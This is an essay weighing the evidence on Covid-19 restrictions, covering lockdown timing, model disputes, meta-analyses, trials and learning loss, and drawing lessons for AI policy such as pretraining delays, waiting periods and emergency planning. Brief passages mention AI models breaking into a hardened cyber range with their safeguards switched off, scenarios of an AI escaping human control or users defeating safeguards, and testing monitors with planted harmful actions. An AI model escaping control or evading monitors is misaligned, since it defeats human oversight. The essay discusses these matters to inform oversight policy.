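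Another reply to Wood failed. In a widely cited 2020 paper, Flaxman, Ferguson and colleagues estimated that infections surged right up to the lockdown. The fact-checking organisation Full Fact said that Wood had reached a different answer by assuming a longer time from infection to death. Wood's team answers that both papers used essentially the same distribution. It attributes the difference to the Flaxman model's assumption that transmission stayed constant throughout the lockdown. In reality, infections among people at home would die out first while essential workers kept catching the virus, so the average rate of transmission would dip and then recover. A model that cannot represent this change may misdate the earlier peak in infections.

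If Wood is right, the benefit of an earlier lockdown is smaller but not necessarily zero. Suppose infections doubled every three days until 16 March, stayed level for a week, and then halved every fortnight. Starting the decline on 16 March would remove the level week and prevent about 22 per cent of infections. A proportional fall in deaths would have saved about 11,000 of the 48,000 lives lost. This assumes that a lockdown on the 16th would have started the decline at once, which is the point in dispute, but it shows that an earlier lockdown could have saved lives even if infections peaked early.

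The finding is also partly consistent with Hallett's account. If infections fell after 16 March, the obvious explanation is that advice and fear had changed people's behaviour. That fits Hallett's view that milder measures, taken earlier, might have been enough. The remaining disagreement is about the lockdown on 23 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry holds that governments had clear and compelling advice to impose it and were right to follow that advice. That judgement can be fair even if infections were already falling, because ministers had no survey that could have shown this.

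By autumn governments had surveys, but some still waited. Advisers told the Welsh government on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but its two-week "firebreak" did not start until 23 October. If infections were doubling every fortnight, they grew about 2.4-fold in those 18 days. Northern Ireland was advised to impose a six-week closure and chose four weeks. Scotland quickly brought in strict local measures, which the Inquiry credits with slowing growth and avoiding a nationwide lockdown that autumn. Because the countries differed in other ways, this is weak evidence about exactly what worked, but it is stronger evidence that better information does not prevent delay, since everyone by then knew how the virus spread.

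### Plans for a different disease

Britain had planned for a pandemic, so the belief that it was ready had some basis, but the Inquiry's first report found that it had planned for the wrong one. Officials had concentrated on influenza and assumed they could only manage the consequences of a virus, not stop it. They therefore paid little attention to large-scale testing and tracing, and Hallett attributes the inadequate test-and-trace system of 2020 to this flawed planning.

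In 2016 the government also ran two rehearsals. Exercise Cygnus simulated an influenza pandemic, and a smaller exercise, Alice, dealt with MERS, which, like Covid-19, is caused by a coronavirus. But an exercise only identifies what needs fixing, and the Inquiry found that officials had not acted on many of the lessons. The exercises had exposed weaknesses, yet by 2020 they had helped to reassure people about them.

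According to *COVID*, an article about Britain's faulty planning assumptions, officials used the lessons of the exercises in February 2020 to plan for a range of scenarios, including a worst case in which 80 per cent of people became infected and half of those showed symptoms. The 80 per cent figure depended on a questionable assumption from simple epidemic models, that everyone is equally likely to catch a virus and pass it on. In reality, people with many contacts tend to catch it first and then become immune, which slows the epidemic more than an average person's immunity would.

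Wood and colleagues give an equation for the final share of people infected, *x*:

*x* = 1 − [1 + (λ − 1)*R*₀*x*]^(−1/(λ − 1))

*R*₀ is the number of people each case infects at the start, and λ measures how much people differ from one another. If *R*₀ is 2 and everyone is alike (λ close to 1), 80 per cent of people eventually catch the virus. The figure falls to 72 per cent with the modest variation in the models that SAGE used, where λ was about 1.2, and to 37 per cent if λ is 2.9, as one group estimated for England and Scotland. Such estimates are hard to make because people who stay at home out of fear slow an epidemic in much the same way as people who are immune.

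This dispute about the model had hardly any bearing on whether Britain should prepare, though it mattered a great deal for predicting the epidemic. Ferguson's team had predicted about half a million deaths in Britain with minimal restrictions. Half that number would still have been a catastrophe, and Britain would have needed more tests and protective equipment in either case. Under deep uncertainty, asking which decisions a disagreement would change is often more useful than waiting for it to be resolved.

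Critics of lockdowns also draw on the first report. spiked's *We still need to reckon with the folly of lockdown* (2024) stresses the report's acknowledgement that lockdown was not part of the planned response, so nobody had time to examine the likely consequences. That is a fair reading. With better planning, ministers might have imposed an earlier lockdown, a milder one or none, but they would have known more about the consequences of their choice. The Inquiry's later lessons, which East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reprints, include planning for several scenarios.

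One cheap preparation would have been to have an infection survey ready to start. In April 2020, two professors of biostatistics wrote in the *Guardian* that it was virtually impossible to know how many people had the virus without testing the entire population continuously. Wood and colleagues point out that random sampling is enough, as later surveys showed. If 1 per cent of people are infected, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about 100 of them, give or take 20. Such a survey would have been nearly useless in January because it would probably have found nobody infected, but by mid-March it could have shown how badly the official count was wrong and, a week or two later, whether infections were falling.

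### Acting on incomplete evidence about AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the equivalent problem in AI an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act before the evidence is clear may adopt useless or harmful measures, but waiting for firm evidence may leave society unprepared when the harm arrives. Ministers faced a similar choice in February 2020, and the pandemic record suggests a way to make it less stark.

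Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 10 if the threat is real. It is worth taking if the chance of the threat is above 10 per cent. A precaution that would prevent the same loss at a tenth of the cost is worth taking above 1 per cent. People who disagree about the probability may still agree that it is above 1 per cent, so they can adopt the cheap measure while they argue about the expensive one. In 2020, the cheap measures were laboratory capacity and a survey, and the expensive one was a lockdown. For AI, giving government experts secure access to test new models is a cheap measure, and halting a company's training runs is an expensive one.

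Waiting can also be worthwhile if it brings information soon enough. In two weeks of January 2020, scientists obtained the genome of the virus and the first studies of patients. A two-week wait in March brought much less new information, while infections multiplied. An AI regulator who wants to wait should therefore ask what evidence is due to arrive, and when.

Recent tests of AI hacking ability suggest that this evidence can change very quickly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether advanced models can break into simulated company networks, or "cyber ranges". In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended range. On 1 December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the two OpenAI models had taken over a hardened network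 without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

The test left out some obstacles that a real attacker would face. Nobody was defending the network, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the setup gave the models extra access at the start. Still, the network had no deliberately planted way in, and the models did original security research to get through it. Eight months passed between the first success on an easy range and complete success on the hardest one.

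That is much less time than most legislatures need to pass a law. It also exposes a weakness of pass-or-fail tests. Infection counts give some warning, because a hundred cases come before a thousand, but a range that no model can beat looks the same whether the next model is close to beating it or years away. Records of how far each model gets before it fails would give earlier warning, although one new model could still cover the remaining distance in a single step. Developers and governments therefore need to decide, before they run a test, how they will respond to a given result.

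### Preparing for an AI emergency

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), by Akash Wasil, Everett Smith, Corin Katzke and Justin Bullock, examines whether the US government could detect and respond to a sudden threat from AI. It draws on counterterrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where officials prepare for threats without knowing their exact form or timing. The paper considers detection and response in three scenarios: a powerful system becomes able to escape human control, a foreign actor steals the weights of an advanced model, and users defeat the safeguards on a public model to develop biological weapons.

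Scenarios like these help because they show who would need to contact whom. But a government can prepare for a few specific emergencies and then face a different one, as Britain did with Covid-19. Defence planners partly address this problem through capability-based planning, which starts from what responders must be able to do across many different threats. For AI, responders might need to be able to check a developer's report independently, reach the right people at every frontier developer within hours, and cut off access to a model without shutting down the hospitals that use it. These abilities would be useful in each of Wasil's scenarios and probably in others that nobody has thought of.

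Some of this work falls to the companies. Mengesha argues that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and say little about how companies would coordinate after one. A developer that finds a dangerous behaviour in its own model may have good reason to think that a rival's model has it too. Without an agreed channel, it must decide during a crisis whom to tell and how much commercially sensitive detail to share. During the pandemic, three of Britain's four governments waited for the fourth, even though they had far more practice at working together than AI companies do.

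Someone also has to maintain the plans between emergencies. The obvious American model is the White House's Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which Congress created in December 2022 to give the country a permanent team for the next outbreak. An earlier White House unit, set up after the West African Ebola epidemic, had lasted only until 2018. The new office opened in 2023 but lost almost all of its staff after the change of administration in January 2025. Gerald Parker, who then led biosecurity at the White House, resigned that July.

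The law creating the office was still in force, but it could not make a president fill the posts. An AI emergency office inside the White House would have the same weakness, and its work would be as easy to neglect in a year without an emergency. Congress could make neglect harder by placing the staff in an agency with its own budget and by requiring public exercises, along with an annual public report on which lessons from the last exercise have not been acted on. Britain held exercises before 2020, but nothing forced ministers to explain why they had not acted on the lessons.

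## What the studies show about whether restrictions worked

Estimates of the lives saved by restrictions in spring 2020 range from about three million in eleven European countries to about six thousand in all of Europe. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about what would have happened without restrictions.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

Suppose one region has a bad outbreak that would kill 100 people in every 100,000, and a lockdown cuts this to 80. Another region has a milder outbreak, never locks down, and loses 50. Anyone who compares the two will find 30 more deaths per 100,000 where there was a lockdown, although the lockdown saved 20. In general:

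observed difference = effect of the lockdown + difference there would have been anyway

Here, 30 = −20 + 50. The 50 is a counterfactual, so nobody can observe it. Separating it from the −20 is the problem of causal identification, which every study of restrictions has to solve or assume away.

Selection bias was rarely small when comparing places with and without lockdowns during the pandemic. Governments often locked down because their outbreaks were severe, which makes lockdowns look harmful. Elsewhere, cautious populations may have elected cautious governments, so some of the apparent benefit of lockdowns would come from people's own caution.

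People also changed their behaviour without orders. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone location data to compare American businesses across boundaries between places with different rules. Customer visits fell by 60 per cent in spring 2020, but legal restrictions accounted for only about 7 of those 60 percentage points. Attributing the whole fall to the orders would overstate their effect on visits more than eightfold. The comparison may still miss part of the orders' effect, since an order in one county can also frighten people in the next.

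Governments also introduced several measures at nearly the same time. Many European countries closed schools, banned events and ordered people to stay at home within about two weeks in March 2020. If two measures always start on the same day, no statistical method can separate their effects. Measures introduced a week apart are also hard to separate when using death figures, because the time from infection to death varies and their effects overlap.

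### Epidemic models and comparisons between countries

The estimate of three million comes from the 2020 paper by Flaxman, Ferguson and colleagues. Wood's team disputes that paper's dating of the British peak. Like Wood's model, the paper's model worked backwards from deaths, but it allowed the rate of transmission to change only when a government introduced a measure. Under that assumption, Flaxman's team estimated that lockdown cut transmission by 81 per cent and that all the measures together prevented about 3.1 million deaths by 4 May 2020.

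The model assumes that without government measures, people would not have changed their behaviour even as hospitals filled up, and transmission would have continued at its original rate until enough people were immune. The 3.1 million is therefore better read as the effect of everything that changed behaviour that March, including fear, compared with life going on as normal.

Sweden illustrates the difficulty, because transmission fell there without a lockdown. The model included a separate local effect for the last measure introduced in each country. Kristian Soltesz and colleagues objected in *Nature* that the model therefore attributed a fall in transmission to Sweden's ban on public events similar to the fall it attributed to lockdowns elsewhere.

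In a 2021 reanalysis, Vincent Chin, John Ioannidis and colleagues applied two of the Imperial College team's models to 14 European countries. In the model based on the dates of government measures, lockdown was the most effective measure. In the model based on data about people's movements, lockdown had little or no benefit because transmission was already low when it began. The second model fitted the data better, but this doesn't settle whether lockdown worked, because orders affect movement and a model based on movement can hide their effect. Still, anyone relying on a single modelled figure, such as the UK Inquiry's 23,000 avoidable deaths, should know how much it changes under another reasonable model.

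Jan Brauner and colleagues used differences in timing between countries to estimate how much each measure reduced transmission. Their 2021 paper in *Science* covered 41 countries up to the end of May 2020.

| Measure | Estimated reduction in transmission |
|---|---|
| Limiting gatherings to 10 people | 42% |
| Closing schools and universities | 38% |
| Closing most non-essential businesses | 27% |
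| Adding a stay-at-home order | 13% |

The effects multiply. If each infected person would otherwise infect 3.3 others, the first three measures bring the number down to 3.3 × 0.58 × 0.62 × 0.73, or about 0.87. The epidemic shrinks whenever this number is below one, so in this example it is shrinking before anyone has to stay at home. The stay-at-home order lowers the number to about 0.75. This supports Wood's suspicion that infections in England peaked before 23 March. It does not show that compulsion was unnecessary, because closing most businesses is itself a severe legal restriction.

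These estimates are also very uncertain. The estimated effect of a stay-at-home order ranged from a slight increase in transmission to a reduction of about 30 per cent. School closures are even harder to interpret because they coincided with rising public alarm, and the model could not separate their effects. Several of the same researchers studied the second wave in 114 regions of Europe and estimated that closing schools reduced transmission by only about 7 per cent. Closures may have achieved less by then because schools had adopted precautions, and the first estimate may also have been too high. Either way, a government that used the spring estimate to plan for the autumn would have greatly overestimated the effect of closing schools.

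### Why the big reviews disagree

In 2023 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, reviewed the evidence on masks, distancing, testing, border controls, ventilation and public communication, including more than 300 studies on distancing. It concluded that early and strict packages of measures were "unequivocally effective" at limiting infections.

That word is stronger than the evidence supports. Almost all the studies were observational, and the team that reviewed masks judged most of the studies it covered to be at high risk of bias. Agreement among hundreds of papers is less reassuring if many of them mistakenly attribute the same voluntary changes in behaviour to government orders. The Royal Society also looked mainly at infections and did not weigh the measures' downsides.

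The economists Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke reached almost the opposite conclusion. They looked only at deaths and left out epidemic models like Flaxman's. Their search found more than 19,000 papers, of which 22 provided estimates they could combine. Their main result was that the average lockdown of spring 2020 reduced Covid deaths by 3.2 per cent, or about 6,000 deaths in Europe and 4,000 in the United States. The figure that UnHerd used against the Inquiry came from this review. In the same analysis, studies of specific measures gave a combined estimate of a 10.7 per cent reduction, which gets much less attention.

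Critics first objected to how the economists chose studies. The economists excluded studies of whether locking down early worked better than locking down late, which is what the UK Inquiry wanted to know. They also counted any compulsory measure as a lockdown, even a mask rule.

The weighting was also a problem. Meta-analysts usually weight each study by 1/(standard error)², so a study with a standard error of 1 point counts 25 times as much as one with a standard error of 5. In the first version of the paper, from January 2022, one study with an estimate near zero dominated the main calculation, which gave an average reduction of 0.2 per cent, while a simple average of the same studies gave about 7 per cent. A small standard error can mean that a study used a lot of data, but the study's comparison may still be unfair.

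Still, the 3.2 per cent and the 3.1 million are less contradictory than they look. Herby and colleagues compared strict policies with the mildest ones, under which people received advice and were already frightened. Flaxman and colleagues compared everything that happened with no response at all. Changes in behaviour may have saved a very large number of people, and legal compulsion may have increased that number only slightly.

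In 2024, Eran Bendavid of Stanford and Chirag Patel of Harvard examined how much findings about whether restrictions worked depend on the analyst's choices. Using daily data from 181 countries, they ran 99,736 models with different combinations of policies, outcomes and statistical methods. In 42 per cent of the models, outcomes improved after governments tightened the rules. No subset of models gave a clear result either way, and they concluded that strong claims about the effects of government responses may lack empirical support.

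However, counting models is not a reliable way to judge whether restrictions worked. If governments tighten restrictions when an epidemic is getting worse, most simple models will wrongly suggest that tightening makes it worse, and running tens of thousands of them repeats the mistake. Bendavid and Patel did show convincingly that an analyst who wants a particular answer from country-level data can find a model that gives it, so one more regression across countries should change few minds.

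### The American states

Comparing US states is a better test than comparing countries, because the states share a currency, a national government and roughly the same news. Macedo and Lee told Vanable (2025), in *ABC Interview*, that Democratic governors imposed stay-at-home orders sooner and kept them longer. If the orders saved many lives, stricter states should have had noticeably fewer deaths before vaccines arrived. Macedo and Lee find that how strict a state's restrictions were had no overall effect on its death rate.

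They also find that Republican-led states had higher death rates once vaccines were available. This helps their argument, because it suggests that comparing states can detect a large effect when there is one. They conclude that we still don't know which NPIs worked, "if any".

Some of their supporting evidence is weaker. They told Vanable that Scotland's official inquiry had found insufficient evidence for lockdowns, distancing and mask mandates, but that finding comes from a report that one physician, Ashley Croft, wrote for the inquiry, not from the inquiry itself. A favourable review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, stresses that leading epidemiologists opposed NPIs before 2020. But according to the review, they objected mainly because of the harm the measures would do, so their opposition is weaker evidence about whether the measures would reduce infections.

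In *Reflections and Revisionism*, published in the *Michigan Law Review*, the health-law scholar Parmet (2026) leaves the statistics to epidemiologists but raises two problems. Macedo and Lee appear to overlook the spread of the virus between states, and do not seem to control for enforcement or compliance. Parmet has a stake in the dispute, since she helped write a March 2020 letter that their book criticises. Both problems are real, though, and both would usually make restrictions look less effective than they were. Suppose a strict state's rules prevent 20 deaths per 100,000 people at home and, by reducing the number of infected travellers, 5 per 100,000 in the lax state next door. A comparison of the two states will show a benefit of only 15 per 100,000.

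Parmet also objects that the book generally treats NPIs as one thing, when they range from ventilation standards to confining people at home. She points out that most governors had gone a long way towards reopening by summer 2020. For much of the period, then, researchers had less difference between strict and lax states to study than one would expect from the political argument. She still concedes that the restrictions "were not as effective as many hoped".

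In the other reply, a letter in Princeton Alumni Weekly, a Princeton critic calls the book's statistical analysis simple and its review of the science seriously flawed. The critic argues that the international literature shows that control policies reduced transmission, and that 300,000 American deaths could have been averted before vaccines became widely available. But the critic credits "choices by policymakers and the public", most of them short of lockdown. Macedo and Lee could accept that people saved lives by being careful and still deny that the orders added much.

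A more basic weakness is that fifty states are too few to detect a moderate effect. Suppose 25 states are strict and 25 are lax, and that differences in age, health, crowding and the date the virus arrived make death rates vary by about 40 per cent around the average. The gap between the two groups then has a standard error of 40 × √(2/25), or about 11 per cent of the average death rate. Researchers usually want a gap about twice that size before treating it as real, so they would usually miss a true 10 per cent reduction in deaths. About 400,000 Americans had died by January 2021, so a reduction of that size would be about 40,000 lives. Adjusting for age and health reduces the noise but cannot remove it. Macedo and Lee therefore have good evidence against the claim that stricter states avoided most of their deaths, but much weaker evidence that the restrictions did nothing.

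A 2024 study in *JAMA Health Forum* by Christopher Ruhm, an economist at the University of Virginia, found that restrictions reduced deaths. It compared excess deaths across US states from July 2020 to June 2022. Ruhm estimated that if every state had imposed restrictions like those of the ten strictest states, there would have been 118,000 to 248,000 fewer excess deaths, a reduction of 10 to 21 per cent from the total of 1.18 million. Changes in behaviour accounted for about half to four-fifths of the difference.

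However, Ruhm's results do not support lockdowns. Mask rules and vaccine mandates were associated with lower death rates, while limits on activities mostly had no association with death rates. His data also begin after the first lockdowns had ended. And states that chose mask rules probably differed in other ways that he could not fully measure. On the most disputed measures, closures and stay-at-home orders, Ruhm is closer to Macedo and Lee than their headlines suggest.

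### The few randomised trials

Random assignment solves the identification problem because any other differences between the groups should be due to chance. The largest trial of an NPI took place in 600 Bangladeshi villages, with about 340,000 adults, between November 2020 and April 2021. Jason Abaluck and colleagues gave out and promoted masks in half the villages. Proper mask wearing rose from 13 to 42 per cent, and symptomatic infections confirmed by blood tests fell by about 9 per cent. Surgical masks did better than cloth ones, for which the result was unclear.

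Even this trial's findings are disputed. The researchers could not hide from villagers which group they were in, and staff enrolled more people in the mask villages. Critics who reanalysed the data pointed out that the raw difference between the two groups was only 20 confirmed cases out of more than 2,000. The trial also tested mask promotion rather than a mandate or universal mask wearing. A Danish trial of about 6,000 people found infections in 1.8 per cent of those advised to wear masks and 2.1 per cent of the others. The Danish trial was too small to distinguish a useful benefit from none, and could measure protection only for the wearer.

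In May and June 2020, researchers in Oslo randomly assigned nearly 3,800 gym members either to return to training or to stay away. They found one infection among about 3,000 people tested. This was reassuring for gyms in a city with hardly any virus, but it provides little evidence about gyms in a winter wave. A later, more informative English trial assigned about 200 secondary schools and colleges either to send home the contacts of infected pupils or to test them daily and let them attend. Infections were similar in the two groups, which suggested that many healthy children had been missing school unnecessarily.

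In spring 2020, Sweden accidentally created something close to a trial when it kept schools open for pupils up to about 16 and moved older ones online. Jonas Vlachos and colleagues compared the families and teachers of the two groups. Parents with a child in an open school were about 17 per cent more likely to test positive than parents whose child was learning online, while teachers in open schools had twice the infection rate of teachers working online. Macedo and Lee emphasise that Swedish teachers did not have a high risk of severe illness compared with people in other occupations. Both findings about teachers can be true because they use different comparison groups. The result for parents suggests that closing schools slowed the wider epidemic only a little, and the higher infection rate among teachers suggests that open schools needed to protect their staff.

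There was time to run more trials. The British drug trial RECOVERY started in March 2020 and by June had shown that a cheap steroid, dexamethasone, reduced deaths among very ill patients. Doctors already had a system for randomising treatments, but education ministries had nothing similar. Trials of NPIs are also harder to run, because researchers must randomise whole schools or villages to capture spread between people. When Atle Fretheim, of the Norwegian Institute of Public Health, proposed a trial of reopening schools, the government did not take it up.

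Political obstacles to randomised trials probably mattered more than methodological ones. A minister who announces a trial admits to not knowing whether the policy works, while asking people to make sacrifices for it. Macedo and Lee quote a 2006 report by the US Institute of Medicine, which warned that politicians in a crisis would want to adopt such measures "even in the absence of proven benefits". Letting a lottery decide whose school opens also seems unfair, though governments reopened schools, shops and regions in stages anyway. If they had drawn lots for the order, it would have been no less fair than many of the orders they chose, and they would have learned much more about whether the restrictions worked.

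### What survives

Almost nobody disputes that reducing contact between people reduces transmission. Fear of infection and government orders both worked this way. There is reasonably good evidence that limiting gatherings and closing crowded indoor businesses slowed the first wave. Border quarantine worked in places that had few infections and could enforce it. New Zealand, for example, went for long periods without community spread, which is too large an effect for fear alone to explain.

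The best evidence suggests that programmes that persuaded people to wear masks had a modest benefit, which was larger with better masks. There is only weak evidence that stay-at-home orders added much to other restrictions, or that closing schools did much by itself after the first wave. Nobody has shown that these two measures had no effect, but both imposed heavy burdens, so a government that wants to repeat them needs better evidence.

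The value of a restriction also depended on how long it delayed infections and what happened in the meantime. Delaying an elderly person's infection from November 2020 to the following summer could save their life, because a vaccine arrived in between. A three-week delay in the middle of a wave might only change the date of death, unless it kept a hospital from being overwhelmed. Two months of data are not enough to distinguish these cases.

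### A modelled delay to dangerous AI

There is less evidence on AI policy. Governments and companies have only just begun to try measures that slow AI development, and the harms they fear most have not occurred. Estimates of what the measures achieve therefore come almost entirely from modelling.

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and usually the largest stage of training) by at least six weeks. In the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. No incident prompted the decision. He calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

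The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, calculated that Anthropic's 42-day delay of one training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, adds that the model behind this estimate probably understates the effect slightly. The effect is much shorter than the delay because Anthropic did not stop its research, so its staff and existing models could keep improving the methods that the next model will use.

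A simplified calculation shows which assumption matters. Suppose the new model would make research faster by a fraction *s*. Without it for 42 days, the company loses 42*s* days' worth of progress at the old speed, and makes this up at the new speed once the model arrives:

net delay = 42 × *s*/(1 + *s*)

If the new AI model speeds up research by 6 per cent, the net delay is 2.4 days. The delay is 14 days if the speedup is 50 per cent, and 21 if research doubles in speed. The project's own model is much more elaborate, but it also relies on an assumption about how much each new AI system speeds up work on the next, which nobody has measured well.

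Other slowdown measures get very different results from the same group or its model.

| Measure | Modelled delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay, research continues | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research; 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
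| The same wait, set at 60–90 days | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same milestones | Lifland |
| Capping capabilities research at 15% of computing power | About a year to the "intelligence explosion" | Larsen and Dean |

The last figure is a rough estimate from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) for a cap starting in January 2027. The waiting periods have a larger effect than the pretraining delay because they apply to every new model, so their effects add up. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports similar results for waiting periods, including 37 days for a two-week wait, though it measures the delay to superintelligence, a later milestone. It also uses the AI Futures Project's model, so the agreement confirms the arithmetic more than the assumptions.

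Changing one assumption can shift the forecast much more than any of these policies except the cap. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, adapted the project's model by supposing that AI systems improve slowly at judging whether a research result will matter in real use, a skill that is hard to train because success is hard to measure. The model then predicts AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything in February 2029. If the skill improves as quickly as other research skills, the date moves 20 months earlier, to June 2027, whereas Anthropic's delay changes the date by two or three days. Some errors cancel when forecasters compare a run with the policy to a run without it, but an error about how quickly AI speeds up research does not, because it changes both the date and the estimated effect of a delay.

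Economic models of AI safety have the same limitation. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models the effect of moving computing power from customers to early safety research. In the model, this cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the starting probability is lower. The calculation can help compare ways to fund safety work, but a government can't use it to determine which starting probability is right or whether the research will succeed.

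Models of AI rules can also go wrong by omitting changes in behaviour, as Flaxman's did. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that companies facing a pause might generate training data beforehand to use later. Companies might also move researchers to work the rule doesn't cover, and competitors might speed up. A model that omits these responses will overestimate the rule's effect, just as one that omits voluntary caution overestimates the effect of a lockdown.

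The median can also leave out what matters most about a measure. The AI Futures Project points out that limiting research to older models causes longer delays if AI progress would otherwise be very fast, which is when the danger is greatest. Someone who doubts that AI will accelerate its own development should expect the rule to change little and so has less reason to oppose it.

Finally, Anthropic delayed training to make its weights harder to steal, which the two-to-three-day estimate does not measure. If the weights are much harder to steal in January than in November, the delay may have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. Outside evaluators could test whether security improved by trying the same kinds of attack before and after the delay.

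### Which AI measures could be tested

Safeguards against misuse are the easiest to test because a company has millions of users and can recruit testers. It could randomly give 200 testers one of two versions of a filter, set them the same forbidden tasks and count how many succeed with each version. OpenAI used a similar design in 2024 to study biological risk. It gave 100 biology experts and students either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. The group with GPT-4 did slightly better, but the difference could have been due to chance. The result is out of date for today's models, but the method is still useful. Companies could also plant harmful actions at random among the work of AI agents and count how many the monitoring system catches.

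Waiting periods need a different study design. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a fixed period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90, during which developers use new versions of a model only for safety testing. If a few models waited the full 90 days and testers recorded when they discovered each serious problem, regulators could see which problems a shorter wait would have missed. Suppose testers found 20 problems, 18 of them by day 10. The other 80 days might still be worthwhile if one of the remaining two problems was grave. The study would miss problems that nobody found. It would also need repeating, because annawang expects more capable models to have problems that take longer to surface.

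Anthropic calls its 14-day wait "an experiment" in an announcement quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. A record of what testers find on each day of the wait would give both sides better evidence, particularly if Anthropic published beforehand what result would make it lengthen the wait.

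Measures that apply to whole companies are harder to test because there are few companies. Suppose a government places independent evaluators in two of five frontier developers, chosen at random, and both then have fewer serious incidents than the other three. There are ten ways to choose two companies from five, so this would happen by luck one time in ten even if the evaluators had no effect. Placing evaluators in all five companies, one after another in random order, would give stronger evidence. There are 120 possible orders, so if incidents fell at each company in turn as its evaluators arrived, the result would be much harder to dismiss as luck.

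Effects would still spill over between the groups being compared, as they did between American states. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims that rivals often become interested in a safety practice once recruits tell them it was why they chose Anthropic. If so, companies still waiting for evaluators might improve too, making the evaluators look less useful than they were. The evaluators might also look worse because a company with evaluators inside it will probably report more of its incidents. Regulators would need to count something that does not depend on who is looking, such as how many planted faults each company detects.

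No trial can show whether a rule prevents a single irreversible catastrophe. Governments will have to rely instead on models, tests of the separate steps that could lead to a disaster, and judgement. But any law that introduces evaluators or waiting periods in stages will have to put the companies in some order, and legislators could choose that order by lot. Drawing lots would cost almost nothing, but it has to be done before the rollout begins.

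## What the restrictions cost and who paid

Even a restriction that saves lives can do more harm than good, and in 2020 governments had much better figures for deaths than for most other harms. The second phase of New Zealand's royal commission found that ministers had considered effects on isolation, health and incomes in many of their decisions but needed "clearer, more specific evidence" about those effects, according to RNZ's *Covid-19 response inquiry finds government's response effective but late, poorly communicated* (2026). The NZ Royal Commission COVID-19 Lessons Learned also concluded that the government took some decisions "without sufficient consideration of all the impacts".

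### Costs that took years to appear

Health officials published Covid-19 deaths every day, but some harms from the restrictions took much longer to measure. A child who fell behind in maths in April 2020 appeared in no statistics until somebody tested them, and a cancer that screening would have caught might go undetected for years. Different institutions also held the figures, with test scores in education ministries, waiting lists in hospitals and debt in treasuries. The New Zealand commission's charts of cervical screening and infant immunisation run to 2025, about three years after the country dropped most of its rules.

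A minister who had to decide by Friday whether to extend a school closure for two weeks was comparing a known number of deaths with a harm that nobody had measured. Each extension added only a little to that harm, so there was no obvious day to stop. Even ministers who cared about children could therefore keep schools closed too long.

Some costs of the restrictions, such as unemployment and lost trade, showed up in figures within weeks or months. Gabel (2026) reports in *Ardern responds to criticism from Royal Commission's final report into Covid response* that New Zealand's Treasury warned that a longer lockdown in Auckland would delay the recovery. The daily death count left out some of the harm from the virus, such as illness that lasted for months after an infection. The commissioners want officials in future pandemics to keep writing regulatory impact statements, which set out the likely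 effects of a rule before ministers adopt it.

### Lost schooling

The most careful estimate of lost learning comes from Betthäuser, Bach-Mortensen and Engzell, in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence on learning*, published in 2023. They combined 42 studies from 15 countries that compared pupils' progress before and during the pandemic. To put different tests on one scale, they divided the change in progress by the standard deviation, a measure of how much pupils differ from one another:

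*d* = (average progress during the pandemic − average progress before it) / standard deviation

The combined estimate was a learning loss of 0.14 standard deviations. Pupils normally gain about 0.4 in a year, so the average child lost 35 per cent of a year's learning, with a margin of error from about 25 to 43 per cent. The loss appeared early in the pandemic and had neither shrunk nor grown much by spring 2022. It was larger in maths than in reading, and most estimates showed the gap between richer and poorer children widening. In the four middle-income countries with data, the typical loss was about three times as large as in rich countries.

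About half the studies the team found had a serious or critical risk of bias. The team excluded those at critical risk, and its results were similar when it also left out those at serious risk. A common fault was to compare only two dates, which counts any decline already under way as an effect of the pandemic.

The 35 per cent also covers everything that disrupted learning, including teachers' illness and anxiety at home. Betthäuser and colleagues wanted to test whether longer closures led to larger losses, but had too little data. The one Swedish study in their review found no loss, which fits a country that kept schools open for younger pupils. The one Danish study also found no loss, although Denmark closed its schools. *Learning Loss and Recovery from the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a review by Dela Cruz, Adona and colleagues for the Asian Development Bank, does link closures to losses. It covers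 more developing countries than rich ones, and associates a year of closure with 1.1 years of lost learning, which falls to half a year after schools reopen.

Newer test results are bad, but the pandemic explains only part of the decline. PISA is an international test of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Between 2022 and 2025, average scores in OECD countries fell by 9 points in maths and 14 in reading, to the lowest levels on record. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* equates about 20 points with a year of schooling. Maths scores had already fallen by 15 points between 2018 and 2022. In *International launch of PISA 2025*, OECD secretary-general Cormann (2026) pointed out that results in many countries were slipping well before 2020. Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's education director, called the pandemic "not a compelling explanation", according to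 K-12 Dive.

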